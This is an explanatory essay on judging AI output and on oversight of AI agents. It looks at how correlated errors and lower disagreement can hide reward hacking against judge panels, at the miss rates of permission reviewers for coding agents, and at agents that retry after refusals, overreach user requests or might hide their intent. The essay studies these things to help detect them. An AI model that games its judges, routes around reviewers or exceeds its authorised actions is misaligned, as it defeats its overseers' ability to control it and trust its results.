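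The more answers a maker can try, the more this error matters. Afrin and Shihab prove that if a system picks the best-scoring of K answers, the average score will overstate the chosen answer's quality by an expected amount of at most

√(2v ln K),

where v is the error variance of the panel's average. This leaves out any bias that applies equally to every answer to the question, since such a bias can't affect the choice. It also assumes that extreme errors are rare. With 32 answers, the limit is 2.6 points for panel 1 and 3.9 for panel 2. It grows slowly with K, so going from 32 answers to 1,024 raises both limits by about 41%.

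### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

Suppose all four judges give a long answer 8 and a short one 6. The long answer may be two points better, or the two may be equally good and every judge may add two points for length. The scores are the same in both cases, and so is every statistic calculated from them, including disagreement.

Afrin and Shihab's proof generalises this example. For any pattern h of extra points that averages zero across answers, adding h to the answers' true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error changes the shared error but leaves every score the same. The scores therefore aren't enough to determine the shared error, however many judges there are. Similarly, an insurer's reported rate of illness wasn't enough to determine its willingness to game. A developer also needs either an assumption about how the errors behave or a measure of quality from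 outside the panel.

### Outside anchors

Afrin and Shihab call such a measure an anchor. It could be a known answer to a mathematics problem, a test that runs code, or a judge kept out of the panel. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the right answers to 10% of the training questions, accuracy stayed high throughout the longer training that had previously led to collapse. With 1%, it declined only slightly.

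Random errors in the anchor look exactly like errors shared by the whole panel. If the anchor rates an answer two points too low, all four judges will seem to have overrated it by two points, even if they rated it correctly. Disagreement among the judges can't distinguish the two kinds of error, because the differences between their ratings don't depend on the anchor.

Two anchors can solve this if their errors are independent of each other and of the panel's. Call the panel's error ē and the anchors' errors η<sub>1</sub> and η<sub>2</sub>, all with an average of zero. The panel differs from the first anchor by ē − η<sub>1</sub> and from the second by ē − η<sub>2</sub>. Over many answers, the product

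(ē − η<sub>1</sub>)(ē − η<sub>2</sub>)

averages to the variance of ē, since all the terms containing an anchor's error average to zero. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, a single very noisy anchor gave an estimate of 1.626 and two equally noisy anchors gave 0.623.

Real anchors are harder to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible anchors. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems, where a developer can check the answers anyway. On open-ended questions, where an anchor would be most useful, the correlation was −0.21, so answers that scored higher with one model tended to score lower with the other.

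The theory also gives a guaranteed upper limit on the panel's error, but with only 80 pairs of answers, the limit was too loose to be useful. Afrin and Shihab calculate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

### What the panels achieved

Afrin and Shihab tested how much a panel helps in practice by using five reward models to choose among 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The solutions came from a very small language model that was usually wrong. At least one of the 32 was correct for about 37% of the problems, but choosing by the five-model average gave a correct solution for only 10%.

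The panel still chose a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than a single reward model did on average (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). Its score also overstated the chosen solution's quality by less. More complex ways of combining the scores, including one that gave less weight to judges with correlated errors, did not pick significantly more correct solutions than the plain average. In a separate test, panels of four reward models from three families had an effective size of only about 1.5.

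Afrin and Shihab also tried using disagreement to choose training questions for a maker. In three pairs of training runs, the questions with the most disagreement gave slightly better results than random ones, but the difference was well within the margin of error, and three pairs are too few to show that the method doesn't work. An earlier study by Gleave and Irving, which they cite, also found no advantage over random selection, and found that a reward model's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error.

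### How often language models make the same mistakes

A panel's effective size shrinks when its members make the same errors, and language models often do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one leaderboard of 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others. Whatever the reason, a judge will accept a mistake that it would have made itself.

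Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that works like kappa. It is zero when two models agree only as much as their accuracy predicts. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions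 of the questions (51% against 41%).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides the most detailed figures for panels of judges. Nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority verdict was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). It would have been right on about 94% if the errors had been independent.

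Using judges from different companies hardly reduced the correlation between their errors, which was about 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the overall correlation to 0.46.

Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included items that had divided the 100 people. But ambiguity can't be the main explanation, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

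Disagreement did help locate errors in this test. The panel was wrong on 9.1% of the 319 items where all nine judges agreed, and on 36.9% of the other 681. An auditor who re-reviewed only the disputed items would have found about 90% of the panel's 280 errors and missed the 29 or so that were unanimous. But nobody had written these sentences to fool the judges, and training a maker against the panel would reward it for producing more unanimous errors.

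Newer measurements have not shown that better models solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six leading judges were worth 1.88 independent ones on a standard preference test. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different providers, but only 0.07 between a leading judge and a less accurate open-weight one. A weaker judge may therefore help a panel because it makes different mistakes, if it doesn't make too many. This advantage may depend on the task, since on a safety test the leading judges were not much more accurate than the others, and their errors were not always much more correlated.

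*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in numerical estimates. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the random variation in its answers was independent, so averaging could remove it. But different models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Their errors had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values. In one comparison, averaging 15 models did not reduce their bias, whereas independent errors would have cut it by a factor of almost four.

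### When optimization lowers disagreement

A maker rewarded on the panel's average score gains most from flaws that the judges share. Suppose one trick earns four undeserved points from one of four judges and nothing from the others. It raises the average by one point and produces a disagreement of 3 on Afrin and Shihab's measure. Another trick earns two undeserved points from every judge, which raises the average by two points and produces no disagreement. As training replaces the first trick with the second, disagreement falls to zero while the undeserved reward doubles.

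Developers can accidentally speed this up. One rule that Eisenstein and colleagues tested subtracts the standard deviation of the judges' scores from their average, so disputed answers earn less. Under this rule, the first trick would lower the reward by 0.73 points, so the maker would have no reason to use it. The second would still earn the full two points. The rule works against individual judges' errors, but the hacking that remains causes no disagreement.

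Disagreement can also fall because the judges pass nearly everything, just as two committees disagree less when a conference rejects nearly everything. Honest improvement can also raise the pass rate and so reduce disagreement. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, the reward rose while the maker was learning mathematics and kept rising while its accuracy collapsed, so a higher pass rate and less disagreement would have been consistent with either stage.

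Optimizing against a panel doesn't always reduce disagreement. If the errors in Afrin and Shihab's model follow a normal distribution, best-of-n selection by the average score leaves expected disagreement unchanged, because the judges' distances from the average are independent of the average. Reinforcement learning may temporarily increase disagreement if it produces unfamiliar answers on which the judges' individual errors are larger.

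Disagreement is most likely to rise when one judge supplies the reward and the others only observe, as when Eisenstein and colleagues trained a maker against a single reward model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used this arrangement to look for gaming. A single verifier rewarded the maker for meeting a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer, and three leading judges from different families checked the results. The sign of hacking was criteria that the verifier credited and the three judges rejected. A stronger verifier greatly reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

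Judges that share a rubric can also share its flaws. When the rubric omitted important kinds of failure, even strong judges that followed it preferred the trained maker's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. An observer is therefore most useful if it differs from the rewarding judge in both instructions and developer. Its scores also have to stay out of the reward, because a maker trained on them would learn to satisfy the observer too.

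## What do approval figures for AI agents show?

Approval figures for AI agents show how often a reviewer lets a request through. A rate near 100% may mean that the requests are safe, that the reviewer misses the dangerous ones, or both. Tests with actions known to be dangerous are much more informative because they show how many of these the reviewer misses, and companies published several such tests in 2026. Other experiments show that AI reviewers often disagree or make mistakes because the rules are unclear, with no sign of gaming.

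### Seven refusals in 10,000 actions

In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, the reviewing agent refused 7 of the 720 requests to act outside the sandbox. The coding agent then continued by a safer route in four cases and stopped and asked the user in the other three.

Suppose that D of the 720 requests are dangerous, and that the reviewer refuses a share r of the dangerous requests and a share f of the safe ones. The expected number of refusals is

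rD + f(720 − D).

Very different values of r, f and D give a total of seven.

| Dangerous requests refused (r) | Safe requests refused (f) | Dangerous requests (D) | Dangerous requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any share | 0.97% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0% | about 8 | about 1 |
| 50% | 0% | 14 | 7 |
| 10% | 0% | 70 | 63 |

Trębacz and colleagues estimated r from synthetic cases because OpenAI's traffic contains too few dangerous requests. The reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic "overeager" actions, in which an agent goes further than the user wanted, such as by weakening security or doing something irreversible. If it does as well on real requests, the snapshot contained at most about eight dangerous requests.

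Real cases may be harder to catch, though. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check for the company's coding agent. The check missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real overeager actions. The two sets contain different kinds of danger, and with only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The 52 also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

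OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests from March 2026. Users had already approved these requests, so the figure measures how often the reviewer agreed with them. The other 0.9% could be needless refusals or requests whose dangers the users had overlooked.

A refusal rate also depends on how cautious the reviewer is. Anthropic's check has a quick first stage that leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the false alarm rate was 8.5% for the first stage alone and 0.4% for the two stages together. The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also raised the miss rate on the real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. Someone who saw only the drop in refusals might have thought the agent had become better behaved.

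A refusal also doesn't record why the agent made the request. Anthropic lists four possible reasons for a dangerous action: the agent was overeager, it made an honest mistake, someone had planted instructions in a file or web page it read, or it was pursuing a goal of its own. The check tries to block the action in all four cases. It uses only the user's messages and the agent's actions, and excludes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the decision. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI's reviewer does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent.

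### Retries and user overrides

After a refusal, an agent usually tries something else. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for alternative paths by design. The new attempt may be a safer way to do the job or a way around the refusal, and a count of retries includes both.

Retries can also inflate the number of refusals. In an experiment in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a gate that blocked destructive operations refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. In one of those steps, it refused the same attempt seven times. The gate therefore refused requests in 5.6% of steps but issued at least 11 refusals, most of them to one agent that kept retrying.

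At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues monitor for attempts by the coding agent to game the reviewer. They also stop a run after repeated refusals, partly to make gaming less likely. The limit is three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's documentation. If OpenAI lowered the limit on consecutive refusals from three to two, an agent that kept asking would add fewer refusals to the statistics, even though it was just as persistent.

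Counting sessions instead of actions makes refusals look more common. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included at least one refusal by the automated check. The rate per action could still be very low. If the check refused 0.4% of actions at random, a session with 26 checked actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one refusal.

User overrides could help show which refusals were mistaken. Trębacz and colleagues list overrides among the figures they monitor but don't publish a rate. Like an appeal rate, an override rate would cover only the refusals that someone thought worth contesting. It also wouldn't count dangerous requests that the reviewer approved, because those give the user no refusal to override.

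### People who approve nearly everything

Before companies introduced automated reviewers, users had to answer permission prompts themselves, and many still do. Anthropic earlier reported that users approved 93% of these prompts, and by August 2026 it was reporting 97%. Refusals therefore fell from 7% of prompts to 3%. The agent may have made fewer objectionable requests, users may have become less careful, or different people may have been using it.

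Users were much more critical of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do, and rejected 39% of them. Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that people click through permission prompts by reflex. The contrast does show that users are willing to refuse, but a plan gives them more to object to. Someone may reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different design.

Interviews provide more direct evidence of habit. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they had become less careful over time. They approved familiar prompts almost automatically and sometimes skipped review entirely under time pressure. Unclear prompts may also contribute. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the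 prompt did not make clear what the command would do, with some cases involving both. These are all reports of damage, so they don't show how often careless approval does no harm.

Approval figures leave out the many actions that run without a prompt. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Anthropic's command-line tool had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval and experienced users do so more often. The 97% figure therefore covers only the prompts that users still see, and the mix of those prompts changes as users add rules.

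### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out whether people would notice a dangerous request. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it had no effect, because only the text had changed. Anthropic then ran its automated check on the same commands.

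| | Automated check refused | Automated check approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the automated check caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have caught only six more commands than the check alone.

This test is more informative than the approval rate because the right answer is known. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and two users each refuse 3% of safe prompts. If the first user catches every dangerous prompt, they will approve 96.9% of all prompts. If the second catches only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, they will approve 97.0%. Their approval rates are almost the same, although the second user approves most of the dangerous prompts.

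The disagreement rate on ordinary requests is just as uninformative. If a person approves 97% of requests and a check approves 99.6%, they can differ on at most 3.4% of them. In the seeded test, the testers and the check differed on 77% of the commands. Dangerous requests are so rare in normal work that even a high rate of disagreement on them would barely change the overall rate.

Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a likely explanation, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts. Unless the company randomized when the dangerous commands appeared, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

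The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with real files. They also knew somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. The 89% applies to clearly dangerous commands, and the check's results on the 52 real overeager actions suggest subtler cases are harder.

Evidence from real use points in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users chose which mode to work in and a model graded the harm.

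People can catch a much larger share of overreaching actions when those actions are more common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and approved about 73% of all actions. If only one action in 1,000 had been overreaching, the same people would have approved about 94% with the same care. The tasks and participants differed too much from Anthropic's to show that rarity alone explains the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%.

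Some of these approvals were probably sincere. Of the 34 participants who decided on every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counts both as overreach, but many participants may have been happy for the assistant to phone the airport.

Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then requested approval for an action that went too far, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% among people who decided on every action. Selection explains part of this gap, because anyone who had chosen "never" did not see the request. But even counting the actions that the rules blocked automatically, 60% of the excessive actions went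 ahead. The way a system seeks approval can therefore raise the approval rate, even when the requests are identical.

### Rules that nobody stated

An automated reviewer can't enforce a rule it hasn't been given. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automated reviewers of three widely used coding agents on routine jobs such as restarting services and deleting old files. In one example, the user asked the agent to delete outdated files from a range of experiments. Under the benchmark's rules, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the reviewer approved.

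The three reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission. At these rates, a reviewer that refused seven such requests would have approved between 8 and 93 others. Yet 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so most of these approvals were reasonable readings of an incomplete request. Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not consistently help.

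Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had the reviewers judge the same recorded actions again. Wrong approvals fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and wrong refusals fell from 10–42% to 2–3%. The smallest of the three reductions in wrong refusals could be due to chance. The added rules also determined which actions counted as unauthorised in the benchmark, so users who write their own rules may see less improvement.

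A refusal rate can rise because reviewers have become more accurate. In a separate comparison, nine models judged 227 of the recorded actions. They refused about 36% on average when given the original requests, and about 61% of the same actions when the missing rules were added, because they then recognised most of the unauthorised ones. A manager might have mistaken the increase for worse behaviour by the agents or obstruction by the reviewers.

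Clear rules can also lower the refusal rate, because they change what agents ask for. When the three agents repeated the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs.

### Models that read the same rules differently

Even detailed written rules leave room for disagreement. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for weak points in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. They took pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs. A model cannot both follow that instruction and give sound business advice.

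This produced more than 300,000 scenarios. Twelve models from four developers answered them, and another model scored how far each answer favoured or opposed each of the two values, from 0 to 6. The disagreement on a scenario was the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value, taking the larger of the two. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 scenarios.

To see whether unclear rules were responsible, Zhang and colleagues checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three judge models decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. All five models' answers failed or were ambiguous in 9.7% of the scenarios with high disagreement, compared with 0.7% of those with low disagreement.

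If the rules were clear, we might instead expect five very different answers to be more likely to include one that complies than five similar answers, which tend to pass or fail together. When all five fail in different ways, there may be no answer that satisfies the rules. Zhang and colleagues found examples in which one principle required the model to assume the user had good intentions and another required it to avoid possible harm, so both helping and refusing broke a rule.

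The judges disagreed as well. Each pair reached the same verdict on 68% to 77% of 5,000 answers, and kappa for the three was 0.42. Zhang and colleagues read cases where the judges differed and attributed most of the disagreements to different interpretations of the rules, not to oversights. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the answer because everything in it was true, while another objected that leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. No judge was consistently the strictest, so adjusting for strictness would not have removed the disagreement.

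This is good evidence that AI systems can disagree honestly, since the judges had nothing obvious to gain from either verdict. The rates will not apply to ordinary use, because the scenarios were designed to be difficult. Unclear rules don't explain every difference, since some of the outlying answers were plainly wrong, such as telling an undecided voter whom to support, and others were needlessly cautious. A low disagreement rate doesn't guarantee that the rules are clear either, because models can share a mistaken reading just as they share other errors.

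### Teams that check less

Agents may also raise few objections because none of them looks for problems. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams were better at achieving business goals but behaved less ethically or safely.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In one version, a single agent did all the work, and in the other, a project manager divided it among eight coders,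 all running on the same model.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's team scored only 3 points lower than the single agent on safety. A team's good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another.

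The agents were all working towards the same goal, so the makers were not trying to get around the checkers. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Across five models, all from Anthropic, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the safety gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues observed the behaviours rather than assigning them, so the percentages don't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. The model that labelled the behaviours had also been told how each program performed, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support every label with a quotation.

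Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when Srinivasan and colleagues told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A reviewer had to approve each coder's work, but a program can fail even if someone has approved every part. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to put one coder in charge of overall safety, with authority to change anyone's work.

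Requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager did not close the gap on the sepsis task either. A coder who never runs the whole program may have no concerns to report, so a team like this can have a very low escalation rate while its program misses most of the patients who need treatment.

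## How should a rising rate be investigated?

An investigator should start with the records, because checking them takes little effort and doesn't imply that anyone did wrong. If the records don't explain the rise, the investigator should examine the cases, then the checkers, and finally what makers and checkers stand to gain. Each test rules out only some of the possible causes.

### Counting, rules and case mix

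The first step is to count both periods using the same definitions. If a dashboard has started to include timeouts or leave out routine approvals, the rise will disappear when someone recalculates the old figures using the new definitions.

The next step is to check whether the rules changed. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) recommends recording which version of the policy was in force for each scored case. With these records, an investigator can see whether the rise began on the day a rule changed. A matching date doesn't rule out gaming, because people may start gaming a new rule as soon as it takes effect, as some loan officers apparently did when a bank tightened its cut-off for consumer loans in January 2009.

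The investigator can then hold the case mix fixed by working out the override rate for each kind of case and weighting it by that kind's old share of all cases. In case A of the 1,000-case example, the overall rate rose from 5% to 8%, but the checkers still overrode 2% of clear cases and 32% of ambiguous ones. With the old mix of 90% clear and 10% ambiguous cases, the overall rate would be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%, so the change in case mix explains the whole rise. A new kind of case has no old rate for comparison, so the investigator can leave such cases out and check whether the rate also rose among the rest.

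Files of the same kind may also have become harder to judge. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) uses a small test with human annotators to estimate how much of a model's error comes from ambiguity in the task. A bank could similarly ask several officers with nothing at stake to independently rate a sample of files from each period. If they disagree more about the recent files, those files are probably more ambiguous.

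### Old cases, judged again

If the rise persists, the investigator can resubmit a frozen set of old cases, mixed in with new ones so that the checkers don't recognise them. The old cases haven't changed, so if the checkers override them more often than before, that suggests a change in the checkers or the rule. If overrides rise only on new cases, the cause is more likely to be those cases or the makers' proposals.

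The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has used this method, which it calls trend scoring, on school tests. Current scorers mark answers from an earlier assessment, and the organisers compare the new scores with the old. NCES, the government agency responsible for the assessment, points out that the percentage of identical scores varies a lot between questions. Each question's percentage therefore needs to be compared with its own past figures.

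The choice of old cases matters too. According to *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022), a report from the testing organisation ETS, the usual comparisons can be badly misleading because of how organisers sample the old papers. The bank in the example could make this mistake by resubmitting 50 files that its checkers had overridden and 50 that they had approved. Unchanged checkers would override only about 13 of the 100, because the original overrides were slips or close calls that they would often decide differently on a second look. The bank would wrongly conclude that its checkers had become lenient. A random sample of old files avoids the problem. Reweighting an uneven sample also corrects the expected figures, but the usual margins of error may no longer apply.

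Honest standards drift, so a rise in overrides on frozen cases doesn't prove that the checkers are gaming. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed language models and can vote that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose when the same voter judged the same pair again. The voters had nothing obvious to gain.

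The site-wide share hardly changed (19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last) because better models kept arriving while voters became harder to please. A manager watching only that figure would have missed both changes.

The models were frozen, but people could ask them whatever they liked, so the questions could change. Chen and colleagues adjusted for language, difficulty and other recorded features but didn't have the text of the questions, so harder questions could still explain some of the rise. They also found the drift was similar for all the models. When they estimated this drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A bank could make the same correction. If overrides rose by three points on new files and by two on comparable frozen ones, about one point would remain to explain.

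AI checkers can change suddenly when a developer replaces one version with another. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that older and newer versions of three language models gave the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, which a user could correct by recalibrating the scores. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals in the main pool the same score, which recalibration can't fix because identical scores don't show which proposals are better. The average score alone would not have distinguished these two failures.

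The new Gemma model was stricter on a set of 48 test proposals, but on a broader pool the difference was much smaller and could have been zero. Frozen cases should therefore resemble the cases the checker normally handles. Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls to the models before a new version scores anything important.

### Fresh judgements on recent cases

Frozen cases can show whether checkers have changed, but not whether they were good to begin with. To test that, the investigator can add seeded cases with known answers, as Anthropic did when it showed 1,053 testers a dangerous command. These cases should include sound proposals as well as bad ones, because a checker who rejects everything would catch every bad one.

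A blind re-review of a random sample of recent cases needs at least two reviewers for each case. If the reviewers agree with an override, the maker's proposal was probably wrong, and if they agree with the maker, the override probably was. If they disagree with each other, the case may be ambiguous.

The sample has to include approvals, or it would miss the gaming in case D, where about one in fifteen approvals of clear cases was wrong. At that rate, a random sample of 44 such approvals would have a 95% chance of including at least one error. If only one in a hundred were wrong, the bank would need to sample about 300 for the same chance.

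Random assignment of files can show whose decisions are unusual. If one maker's proposals are often overridden no matter which checker reviews them, the case mix is an unlikely explanation, and the proposals deserve a closer look. The same applies to the decisions of a checker who often overrides proposals no matter which maker wrote them. An honest officer with unusual standards would produce the same pattern. Where random assignment is impractical, a bank can rotate clients between officers or examine randomly chosen loans, as in the studies of the Argentine bank and the American shared loans.

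### How many cases are enough?

To compare override rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> from two periods, an investigator needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)²

cases in each period. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

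In case C, needless overrides raised the rate on clear cases from 2% to 5.33%. Detecting a rise of that size requires about 500 clear cases in each period. The bank reviews 900 a month, so one month before the change and one month after it would be enough. But if 20 checkers share the work equally, each sees only 45 clear cases a month, and detecting the same change in one checker would take about 11 months of cases before it and 11 months after. Detecting a smaller rise, from 2% to 3%, requires about 3,800 cases in each period.

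### Errors that pay

Evidence of motive comes mainly from errors that favour the person who made them. Any such pattern needs a comparison with cases where the incentive is weaker or absent, because honest work can produce similar patterns:

- **Bunching at a threshold.** Makers who game a cut-off produce too many proposals that just pass and too few that just fail. Careful makers may also give near misses a second look. If the bank moves the cut-off and the bunching moves with it, the shape of the underlying cases can't be the explanation, and the investigator can check whether the marginal cases turn out worse than their ratings imply.
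- **Repeated submissions.** An honest maker corrects typing errors, some of which help the client and some of which don't. Changes that nearly always help, and that disagree with payslips or credit records, are more suspicious.
- **Timing.** A surge before a bonus deadline may just be a rush to finish work. The investigator can compare officers who are slightly short of their target with those who have already met it.

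The investigator might look at whether checkers approve faster when they must clear a queue, or reject more just before a performance review. The test by Stelmakh and colleagues makes this kind of comparison formally for referees who rank their rivals.

The table shows what each test should find under each cause. A question mark means that the result could easily go the other way.

| Test | Maker gaming | Checker gaming | Ambiguity | Distribution shift | Rule change |
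|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of rule changes | No match (?) | No match (?) | No match | No match | Rise starts on the date |
| Same case mix | Rise remains | Rise remains | Rise shrinks | Rise shrinks (?) | Rise remains |
| Frozen cases | No rise (?) | More overrides (?) | No rise | No rise | More overrides (?) |
| Seeded cases | No change | More errors (?) | No change | No change | More errors by the old rule |
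| Re-review of overrides | Mostly upheld | Mostly rejected | Reviewers split | Mostly upheld (?) | Upheld by the new rule only |
| Re-review of approvals | Some wrong | Some wrong (?) | Reviewers split | Some wrong (?) | Few wrong by the new rule |
| Random assignment | Rate follows some makers (?) | Rate follows some checkers (?) | Follows nobody | Follows nobody | Follows nobody |
| Who gains from errors | Makers | Checkers | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular (?) | Nobody in particular (?) |

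Checkers who discover that makers are gaming may become stricter with every file, including the frozen ones. If all makers game equally, random assignment will show no difference between them. A checker who games by approving files unread will leave wrong approvals, but one who rejects sound files to look strict may not. Honest mistakes by makers or checkers can look like gaming in every row except the last, and even there, mistakes that consistently lean one way might happen to benefit the person making them.

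### Asking for reasons

Asking people for their reasons can help separate mistakes from honest disagreement. In VariErr, annotators labeled whether a statement followed from a text, contradicted it or did neither. They explained their labels and later judged their own and each other's explanations. One text said that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement was that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction but later rejected their own explanation, presumably because the text gave only the lowest price. Two of the other three annotators accepted it.

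Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected 1,933 explanations for 500 pairs of sentences from four annotators, who later accepted 89% of their own. For 129 of the 878 different labels given to the pairs, every annotator who had chosen the label withdrew their support, so it counted as an error. Removing these errors raised agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50. The pairs still had an average of 1.5 labels each, so much of the disagreement remained.

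A stricter version kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, which raised agreement to 0.69. Some of that increase is automatic, because the procedure discards judgements that the other annotators dispute.

Colleagues' opinions also helped locate the errors. When Weber-Genzel et al. ranked the labels by how little support their explanations received from colleagues, 47 of the 100 most suspect labels were errors. The language model GPT-4 did almost as well, with 46, while a random ranking would have found about 15. A bank could use a similar ranking to choose files for review, but about half of the files it picked might be sound.

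Later work on the same data suggests that the reasons should be interpreted cautiously. Chew and colleagues found that whether an explanation was accepted depended at least as much on who judged it as on the sentences, although four judges are too few for a precise comparison. Certain pairs of annotators also accepted each other's explanations unusually often or unusually rarely. At a bank, a maker and a checker who nearly always agree might be colluding, or they might have had the same training.

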